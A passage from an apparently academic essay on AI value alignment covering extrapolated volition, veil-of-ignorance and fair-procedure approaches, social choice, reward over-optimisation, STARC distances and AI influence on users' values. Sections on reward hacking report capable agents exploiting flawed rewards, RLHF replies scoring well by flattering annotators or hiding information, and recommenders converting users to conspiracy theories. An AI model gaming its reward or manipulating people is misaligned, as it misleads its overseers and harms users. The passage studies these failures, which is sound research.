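Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, goes much further. A very capable AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had matured further as a community. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky argued that programmers have no right to a larger vote than anyone else, as Baum (2020) reports in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. The proposal also allows for moral progress,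 whereas an AI built in 1800 around people's actual values might have preserved slavery.

Coherent extrapolated volition would have an AI follow the wishes people would have if they were wiser, but nobody can check what those wishes are because the wiser people don't exist. A badly mistaken extrapolation could look like wisdom that we are too ignorant to appreciate. The designers would also have to decide what counts as knowing more, and in what order the imaginary people learn it. Requiring agreement offers some protection, because the AI would hold back where extrapolated wishes conflict, but an error that affects everyone's extrapolation in the same way would still produce agreement. Coherent extrapolated volition is therefore more useful as a description of what one might hope for than as a standard for a system that developers need to test.

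### Agreement and fair procedure

Contractualists hold that principles bind people who could agree to them on fair terms. Rawls asks which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their wealth, race, religion or talents. Gabriel applies this thought experiment to AI and expects people to choose safety and rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they would want opportunities for human control and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off.

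Neuman points out that the veil doesn't guarantee this last result. Harsanyi's impartial observer also chooses without knowing who they will be, but maximises expected utility and so arrives at utilitarianism. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Laura Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who didn't know their own position in the group more often chose to help the worst-off member. This is some evidence for Rawls's prediction, although people might treat risk differently when more is at stake than in a game.

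One objection is that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. A resident who loses a quiet street has not consented to the loss merely because she would have consented had she not known where she lived. Other critics whom Neuman reviews argue that people who set aside their race may also have to set aside what they know about racism, so a view that looks impartial may be the view of people whom racism never affected.

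The best reply is that the veil of ignorance is a test for bias, not a contract. If a landlord supports turning immigrants away, but wouldn't if he might turn out to be an immigrant himself, he has learned that his support depends on his own position. The test could also exclude relevant experience, so developers can ask people who have suffered discrimination to describe it to everyone else before anyone chooses.

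Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose that everyone with a stake in an AI system should actually negotiate and agree on the norms for its particular role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. A letting agent, for example, has duties to tenants, landlords and neighbours, so the town's majority would not automatically decide how software in that role behaves. But real negotiations involve inequalities, and a tenant who urgently needs a home may agree to terms that nobody should offer.

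Gabriel concentrates on finding a fair process for choosing principles. People may accept the same principle for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. One person may support human rights because they believe life is sacred, and another because rights have a good record of reducing harm. Rights against violence have wide support but give an AI little guidance when violence isn't at issue, while rights to goods such as health care would guide it more often but have less support. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines that converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness. But the guidelines differed on what the principles meant, and people from Africa and South and Central America had little part in writing them.

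Gabriel defends this approach again in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), written with Geoff Keeling. They argue that developers must be able to justify an AI's behaviour to the people it affects, and that neither following the user's intentions nor a general aim of being helpful, honest and harmless achieves this, because both fail to take proper account of other people who have different beliefs about value. They conclude that AI systems should follow principles that come from fair processes.

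Fair processes can still produce unjust results. Kim and Donaldson recall that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. A defender of fair procedure can rightly answer that the convention was unfair because the men who stood to lose had no seats there, but this answer relies on a view about who should have been included. Even a vote that included everyone could go badly for a minority, so the process needs to protect some rights from the majority and allow people to correct moral errors later.

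With those protections, fair procedure is the most defensible premise for decisions that affect many people. It doesn't require anyone to know the true moral theory, and it provides a reason why the result binds even the people who lose. For private choices, informed preferences with small, checkable corrections are usually enough. Both premises rest on the assumption that people are free and equal. Data can't establish that assumption, but it is much easier to defend than the claim that an AI should promote whatever people value.

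### Different premises need different data

A developer has to choose a premise before collecting data, because each one makes different information relevant:

| An AI ought to follow | What researchers would need to collect |
|---|---|
| Actual preferences | People's choices, and whether each preference concerns their own life or someone else's |
| Informed preferences | Choices before and after people receive the relevant facts, and whether they accept the correction |
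| Reflective equilibrium | Judgements about cases, general principles, and which of them people give up when they conflict |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | How people's values change as they learn, and which changes they later welcome; the final result can't be observed |
| Contractualist agreement | What people choose without knowing their position, or what affected groups actually negotiate |
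| Fair procedure | Votes and reasons from everyone affected, and whether the losers still accept the process |

The pairwise comparisons used in RLHF fit only the first row, and only partly, because they rarely show whose life a preference concerns. A developer who has collected nothing else can't defend the resulting reward function by appealing to fair procedure or considered judgement. The annotators never voted on principles, and the people affected by the chatbot may not have taken part.

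### Who has a say

Seth Baum argues that developers who want an AI to follow society's values have to make three choices first:

- **Standing:** whose values count?
- **Measurement:** how will researchers find out what those values are?
- **Aggregation:** how will they combine them?

Baum argues that society has many possible sets of values, and that the three choices determine which one an AI will follow. On this view, developers can't rely on these choices to avoid imposing their own ethics.

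Self-driving cars show how much it can matter who has standing. Driving faster saves passengers time but uses more energy and causes more pollution for everyone else. Baum cites a study in which a car's programming changed its energy efficiency per mile by 13 per cent. If the car learns how fast to drive only from its passengers, the people who breathe its exhaust have no say, however fairly it combines the passengers' preferences.

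For other groups, it is harder to decide whether to include them. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Children might lack the judgement to vote on an AI's values, but they disagree with adults on some questions, so excluding them changes the result. Future generations can't answer a survey, and people tend to give their interests little weight, although they may vastly outnumber us. Animals have interests but no opinions about AI policy. A developer might want to exclude violent criminals, but ideas about who is dangerous or mad have changed a lot over time.

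An aggregation rule can't settle whose values to include, because somebody has to list the people before the rule can combine their value systems into one result. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on whether to take the motorway or drive through the city, and the motorway wins by two to one. Two people who live beside the motorway then ask to vote as well, because the noise keeps them awake. With their votes, the city route wins by three to two.

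Now suppose there is a vote on whether to include the residents, and each person supports whichever group will choose their preferred route. Ana and Ben vote against including them, and Cleo votes in favour. If only the travellers vote, they exclude the residents by two to one. If all five vote, they include the residents by three to two. Each group votes to keep its own membership, so the vote can't show which group should have held it. Baum illustrates the same problem with women's suffrage, since women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

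Measurement and aggregation have the same difficulty. Using a survey to decide whether to trust surveys or behaviour already relies on a survey. If people vote on how to combine their values, someone has to choose the rule for counting those votes, and different rules can give different results, as the mean and the midpoint of the travellers' weights do when used to choose a road. Asking the AI to work everything out doesn't help, because its designers must first tell it whose views to consult and how. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* argues that people can also manipulate the choices of whose values count, how they are measured and how they are combined.

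The choice of rule also depends on the kind of disagreement it is meant to resolve. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation from social aggregation in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. Moral aggregation weighs different values and uncertainties within one decision, such as when someone is unsure how much efficiency should count. Social aggregation combines the views of different people. They find that value alignment often uses social aggregation to handle both disagreement and moral uncertainty. But the two kinds of aggregation need different justifications. If I am unsure what is right, I can average my own opinions without wronging anyone, but averaging Ana's values with Cleo's may leave one of them with a decision she rejects.

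The reason people's values should bind an AI can settle some questions that a rule can't, including whose values count. If they bind it because people have to live with its decisions, residents beside a motorway should have a say in decisions about it. People who will live there in fifty years should also be given weight, perhaps through representatives, while someone in another country who filled in a survey about the motorway has little claim. If preferences matter because satisfying them is good for whoever has them, animals should count too. Developers should therefore state why people's values matter before deciding whose values to collect.

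### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to make people's endorsement part of the method when they built the moral graph described earlier. In the interviews, a language model wrote a "values card" summarising what each person thought worth paying attention to, and the person could revise it. The aim was to replace slogans such as "pro-life", which identify a side in a dispute, with values that both sides might consider wise, such as attention to whether a woman considering an abortion has people who will support her.

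Participants then read stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. When enough participants agreed, the researchers added an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. A model using the graph would look for the values that participants considered wisest in the situation it faces. This design draws on Charles Taylor's idea that people can justify a value by showing that it improves on the one they held before. The design is close to reflective equilibrium, except that many people judge each change.

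The researchers report that values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest, including those of women who had sought advice about abortion, even though nobody had classed them as experts beforehand. This is an advantage over a simple vote on replies, which would give their experience no more weight than a passing opinion. Most participants also felt well represented and considered the final graph fair.

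The graph does not close the is–ought gap. "Most participants judged this change wiser" is a fact about the participants, and Spizzirri's objection to meta-preferences applies to it. People in a prejudiced town might judge a neighbour wiser for learning to distrust immigrants. The method's best defence is that people have to judge a change in values, not just state a preference, so their agreement is better evidence of considered judgement. But the developer still has to argue that an AI ought to follow such judgements.

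The language model wrote the cards and the stories, so its biases could have affected which changes looked wise. The participants were all American, so non-American users of the same chatbot had no say. Participants may also have been more likely to call the process fair because they had just had a thoughtful conversation. A stronger test would be to repeat the process with different language models and in several countries. Months later, researchers would show participants replies from a chatbot trained on the graph and ask whether they still accept the graph.

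*Full-Stack Alignment*, which shares several authors with the moral graph paper, extends the aim of alignment from AI systems to the institutions around them, such as markets and governments. This makes the question of standing more pressing, since far more people live under a market or a government than use any one chatbot. The paper sets out a research programme but does not provide the larger trial that the moral graph still needs.

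## What happens when a system optimises the learned values

A value system that a developer has measured carefully and can justify will still contain some error. A small error can do great harm once a planner searches for the highest score, as with the false fuel figures for farm tracks.

Suppose a planner has a thousand possible routes, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The learned score is exactly right for 999 of them. The other is a farm track with a true value of 0 and a learned score of 1.1. A developer who tests the scores on randomly chosen routes, each equally likely, can expect a mean error of 0.0011 and will probably judge the scores accurate. But a planner that picks the route with the highest score will always pick the farm track. Its regret, meaning how much worse it does by the true standard than the best available policy, is 1, the maximum possible.

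A lazier planner would do better. If it draws some routes at random and recommends the one with the highest learned score, the results are:

| Routes drawn | Average learned score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

The learned score keeps rising as the search gets larger, but the true value peaks at around 30 draws and then collapses. AI researchers call this over-optimisation. It happens here because a large search almost always includes the farm track, which a small search rarely does.

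A low enough mean error does guarantee low regret. Let *ε* be the mean error, and suppose every option has a chance of at least *p* of appearing in the test. Regret cannot exceed the error on the best option plus the error on the chosen one. Together these two errors contribute at least *p* times their sum to the mean, so regret is at most *ε*/*p*. For the thousand routes this limit is 1.1, which makes the guarantee useless. To keep regret below 0.1, the developer would need a mean error below 0.0001, and with a million routes the mean error would have to be a thousand times smaller still. A chatbot has so many possible replies that the required accuracy could not be achieved on any realistic test. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) studies how a learned reward function can have low training error and still lead to high regret.

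### Distances that bound regret

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) look for a better way to measure the error in a learned reward function. Subtracting the learned reward function from the true one does not work, because doubling every reward can create a large difference without changing how the function ranks any policies. A reward function with tiny values is also close to its own negative, which ranks everything the opposite way. Unless the learned and true reward functions rank all policies identically, or one of them treats all policies as equal, they will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so developers can't expect an imperfect reward function never to mislead.

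STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", removes the differences that don't matter before measuring the rest. A function *c* replaces each reward function with a standard version, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping or redistribution. Dividing by its size *n* removes the effect of scale, and *m* measures the distance between the results:

*s*(*R*) = *c*(*R*) / *n*(*c*(*R*))

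*d*(*R*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub>) = *m*(*s*(*R*<sub>1</sub>), *s*(*R*<sub>2</sub>)).

The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Let *R*<sub>1</sub> be the true reward, *R*<sub>2</sub> the learned one, and *J*<sub>1</sub>(π) the average total true reward of policy π. If the learned reward ranks π<sub>2</sub> at least as high as π<sub>1</sub>, then

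*J*<sub>1</sub>(π<sub>1</sub>) − *J*<sub>1</sub>(π<sub>2</sub>) ≤ *U* × (max *J*<sub>1</sub> − min *J*<sub>1</sub>) × *d*(*R*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub>).

The left side is the true loss from switching to π<sub>2</sub>. The constant *U* depends on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for low regret in the worst case. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions.

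The size of *U* matters in practice. For a single choice between routes, *c* can subtract the average score. The version in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses Euclidean length and halves the result, so distances run from 0 to 1. For the thousand routes it gives a distance of only 0.06, even though the planner's regret is total. The theorem still holds, because *U* must be at least 17 here. A version based on the largest single difference gives the maximum distance of 1, which makes it a much better warning in this case.

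Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. One STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for two earlier measures. The distance is harder to estimate from samples. For a simulated robot arm, two equivalent reward functions had an estimated distance of 0.90 out of a maximum of 2, probably because all sampling noise increased the estimate.

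More fundamentally, calculating the STARC distance requires the true reward function. Researchers have this function in a simulation, but a developer who had it for real people would not need to learn one. STARC is therefore mainly useful for proving theorems and comparing learning methods.

### When a value is missing

Leaving out a value can do more damage than getting one score wrong. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world. More of each is always better, but resources are limited. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues it as far as resources allow.

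If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's goal ends up at its lowest possible level, because as long as one is above its minimum, the robot can take resources from it to improve an attribute in the goal.

Their main example is a recommender system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Each of these has a score that cannot fall below 0, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the goal, because the others are harder to measure. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Optimisation first raises the total to 20, when all four scores are 5. But the system carries on until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are 0. The total is then about 14.1, which is lower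 than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, every sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or bad in the person's view, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. This is typical when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources. Under these conditions, an incomplete goal leads to unlimited loss whichever attributes it includes.

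The result depends heavily on the assumption that all the attributes compete for the same resources. For example, a planner that ignores children's safety does no harm if the fastest routes happen to avoid schools. The model also assumes that the robot never stops optimising. Still, the model explains why an incomplete list of values may seem to work well in early trials and then fail as the system gets better at pursuing those values.

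### Limits that restore a guarantee

One remedy in the paper is to require the robot to keep all unmentioned attributes constant, so that any improvement by the stated goal is a real improvement. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down.

Alternatively, the person can keep updating the goal. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to turn it off immediately, which achieves nothing. But if it never sacrifices more than it needs to, the person can name the attributes that matter most at the moment, let the robot make a small improvement, and repeat. Each step is guaranteed to help. This requires the robot to work slowly enough for the person to react and never to interfere with the updates. Under some further assumptions, combining regular updates with holding the unmentioned attributes constant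 leads to the best possible state.

Developers of language models more often limit the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy. Suppose the reference planner picks each of the thousand routes equally often. A KL limit of 0.37 then prevents a trained planner from choosing any single route more than 10 per cent of the time. This applies to the best route as well as the farm track, because the limit takes no account of whether a route is good.

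Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how loose the limit should be. In their model, the true rewards of replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and a reward function learned from *M* comparisons guides the policy. With a KL limit of *K*, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

*σ* √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

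where *p* is now the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The *K* term applies because a policy so close to the reference cannot do much better than it. The other term applies because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* replies, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Developers should therefore loosen the limit roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit wastes data, and a looser one risks over-optimisation.

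The formula implies that more data helps little, because increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of its logarithm by only 40 per cent.

### Recent measurements

Gao and colleagues established the basic pattern in 2023, using a fixed reward model's scores as the true reward in place of human judgements. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and later fell.

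Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version. Their judge was a model with 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. The predicted formula explained between 95 and 99 per cent of the variation in the highest true reward that each one reached. It also held when about a third of the comparisons differed from the judge's noiseless verdicts, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm then fitted just as well. Because the judge was a model, the experiment doesn't include the ways people's answers can misstate their values.

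*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger reward models lead to better true rewards, while the size of the policy being trained made little difference across the two sizes compared. But more capable agents often exploit a flawed reward function more, which gives them higher learned rewards and lower true ones. Both findings can hold if larger reward models contain fewer errors and more capable agents find more of the errors that remain.

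*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last. It also warns that a reward model that reasons better when judging replies is not necessarily harder to exploit. Accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor substitute for training a policy and examining the result. For example, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains chatbots on the verdicts of reward models that give their judgements as text, then compares the chatbots with one another.

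### How errors combine

Mistakes in measuring, inferring and combining people's values can add up. For example, the three travellers who share a car have an average efficiency weight of 0.7, and the motorway is the better route as long as the weight is below 0.727. If a leading question, an unnoticed habit and a miscounted vote each raise the weight by 0.01, no single mistake changes the route, but together they raise the weight to 0.73 and the planner chooses the city route.

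The travellers lose only 0.03 points because the two routes were nearly equal. In general, if the planner measures time and fuel correctly and these are the only values that matter, the loss from an error in the weight is at most the size of the error multiplied by how much the routes differ in efficiency minus sustainability. For these two routes, that is 0.03 × 1.1, or 0.033. This limit is an advantage of explicit value systems, but it doesn't apply if a value is missing or a fuel figure is false.

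Errors in a single unlabelled score can grow much more. Halpern and colleagues note that training can magnify a small aggregation error. In the standard version of RLHF, the chance of a reply after training is proportional to its original chance times exp(*λr*), where *r* is its learned reward and *λ* sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose two equally good replies are equally likely before training, but an error adds 0.1 to the reward of one. After training, the chatbot is 1.1 times as likely to give that reply as the other if *λ* is 1, and 148 times as likely if *λ* is 50.

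In principle, STARC distances could track the error through the whole process. Let *R*\* be the properly combined reward based on everyone's actual values, *R*<sub>m</sub> the same thing based on what their answers express, *R*<sub>i</sub> based on what researchers infer from the answers, and *R*<sub>a</sub> the reward the developer ends up with. The triangle inequality, which every STARC distance satisfies, gives

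*d*(*R*\*, *R*<sub>a</sub>) ≤ *d*(*R*\*, *R*<sub>m</sub>) + *d*(*R*<sub>m</sub>, *R*<sub>i</sub>) + *d*(*R*<sub>i</sub>, *R*<sub>a</sub>).

Multiplying the right side by *U* and the range of true rewards would give an upper bound on the finished system's regret, but nobody can calculate all the terms. Measuring the gap between people's answers and their actual values requires independent access to those values, and if people construct their preferences when asked, there may be no single *R*\*. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot bound the inference error. The last term depends on which combining rule is justified.

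The distortion theorems cover the path from comparisons to a policy, but they assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. No published bound appears to cover the whole path from people's actual values to an AI's behaviour without assuming away at least one of these errors.

### Testing the finished system

Without such a bound, developers have to test what the system does. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose using as few questions as possible to test whether an AI shares a person's values. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions is enough to test this across infinitely many environments.

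In the route example, suppose any ratio of efficiency weight to sustainability weight between 1.5 and 2.5 is acceptable, and the developer knows that the planner maximises a weighted sum of the two values. Two journeys are enough to check that the planner's ratio is acceptable, one where the routes tie at a ratio of 1.5 and one where they tie at 2.5. If the planner takes the city route on the first and the motorway on the second, its ratio must be in the acceptable range. The developer can then trust its weights on untested journeys.

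Two questions are enough only because the developer already knows how the planner makes decisions. A planner with false fuel figures could answer both correctly and still send people down farm tracks. A chatbot may not maximise any simple formula, in which case its answers to two questions reveal little about its answer to a third. Brown and colleagues' approximate tests, which they tried in grid worlds and simulated driving, are more relevant to systems like these than the exact tests.

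Later work on robots compares behaviour directly. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) checks a learned policy by measuring how far the robot's path strays from a person's demonstration, using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between a point on either path and the nearest point on the other. This requires no reward function, but it measures physical distance rather than how much the deviation matters to the person. A robot that strays by half a metre may have taken a corner slightly wide or driven through a flower bed.

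The most useful check on a system that optimises is probably to test the options it chooses. A thousand test drives on randomly drawn routes would miss the farm track 37 per cent of the time, whereas one drive along the planner's recommended route would find it. Skalse and colleagues point out that testing trained policies in this way is expensive, and that a bad result doesn't show whether the reward function or the training was at fault. The test also requires someone who can recognise a bad result. It is easy to see that a farm track is a bad route, but Tzeng and Dignum list what "correct" alignment looks like among the field's open challenges.

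### When the system changes people's values

A system that people use every day may also change what they value. For example, years of motorway recommendations may lead travellers to prefer motorways. Carroll, Foote and colleagues model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) by letting a person's reward function depend on their state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the AI can change both the world and that state of mind. The same person may then score the same action differently at different times, so a developer has to decide which scores count.

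In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates being shown more at +100. No policy is best by both sets of values, because his original values favour never showing them and his new ones favour always showing them. They call this normative ambiguity.

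If the system counts Bob's rating at each moment, showing him the theories three times earns −100 + 100 + 100, a net gain of 100, so the system converts him. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time of the click.

Using only Bob's initial values also has risks. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his values, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to have doubts. Initial values can also lead a person into a life they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition will push him to become a poet and then ignore his unhappiness.

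Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives, since changing someone's mind often increases rewards only later. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with one irreversible change of mind, influencing a person becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead, provided the changed person would give higher average rewards in the long run. But a short planning horizon encourages clickbait, which gets attention immediately and loses the user's trust later.

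They compare eight possible objectives:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Rewards any influence that wins them over |
| The person at the start | Locks in early values and ignores later unhappiness |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still encourage bad influence |
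| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
| The person at each moment, planning one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still allows clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still lead the person away from it |
| Every possible version, each of which must prefer the AI's behaviour to inaction | Often allows only inaction |

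Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for chatbots to the second row, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. A reply can therefore score well by flattering them or hiding information.

Their main result is that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. They compared the objectives on examples and did not prove that no better one exists. But they have a good reason to doubt that anyone could find one through mathematics alone. The numbers in Bob's example would be the same if the system had offered him piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved, and most people would approve of that. A developer therefore can't tell from Bob's ratings which kinds of influence are legitimate, and has to make that judgment separately.

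Developers can at least find out whether their system is changing people. They could give it to a randomly chosen group first, and later compare that group's values with those of people still waiting for it. If the values differ, the developers could tell the users how the system influenced them and ask whether they accept the change. Bob might still defend his new beliefs, but the developers could also check things that don't depend on his ratings, such as whether the theories are true.
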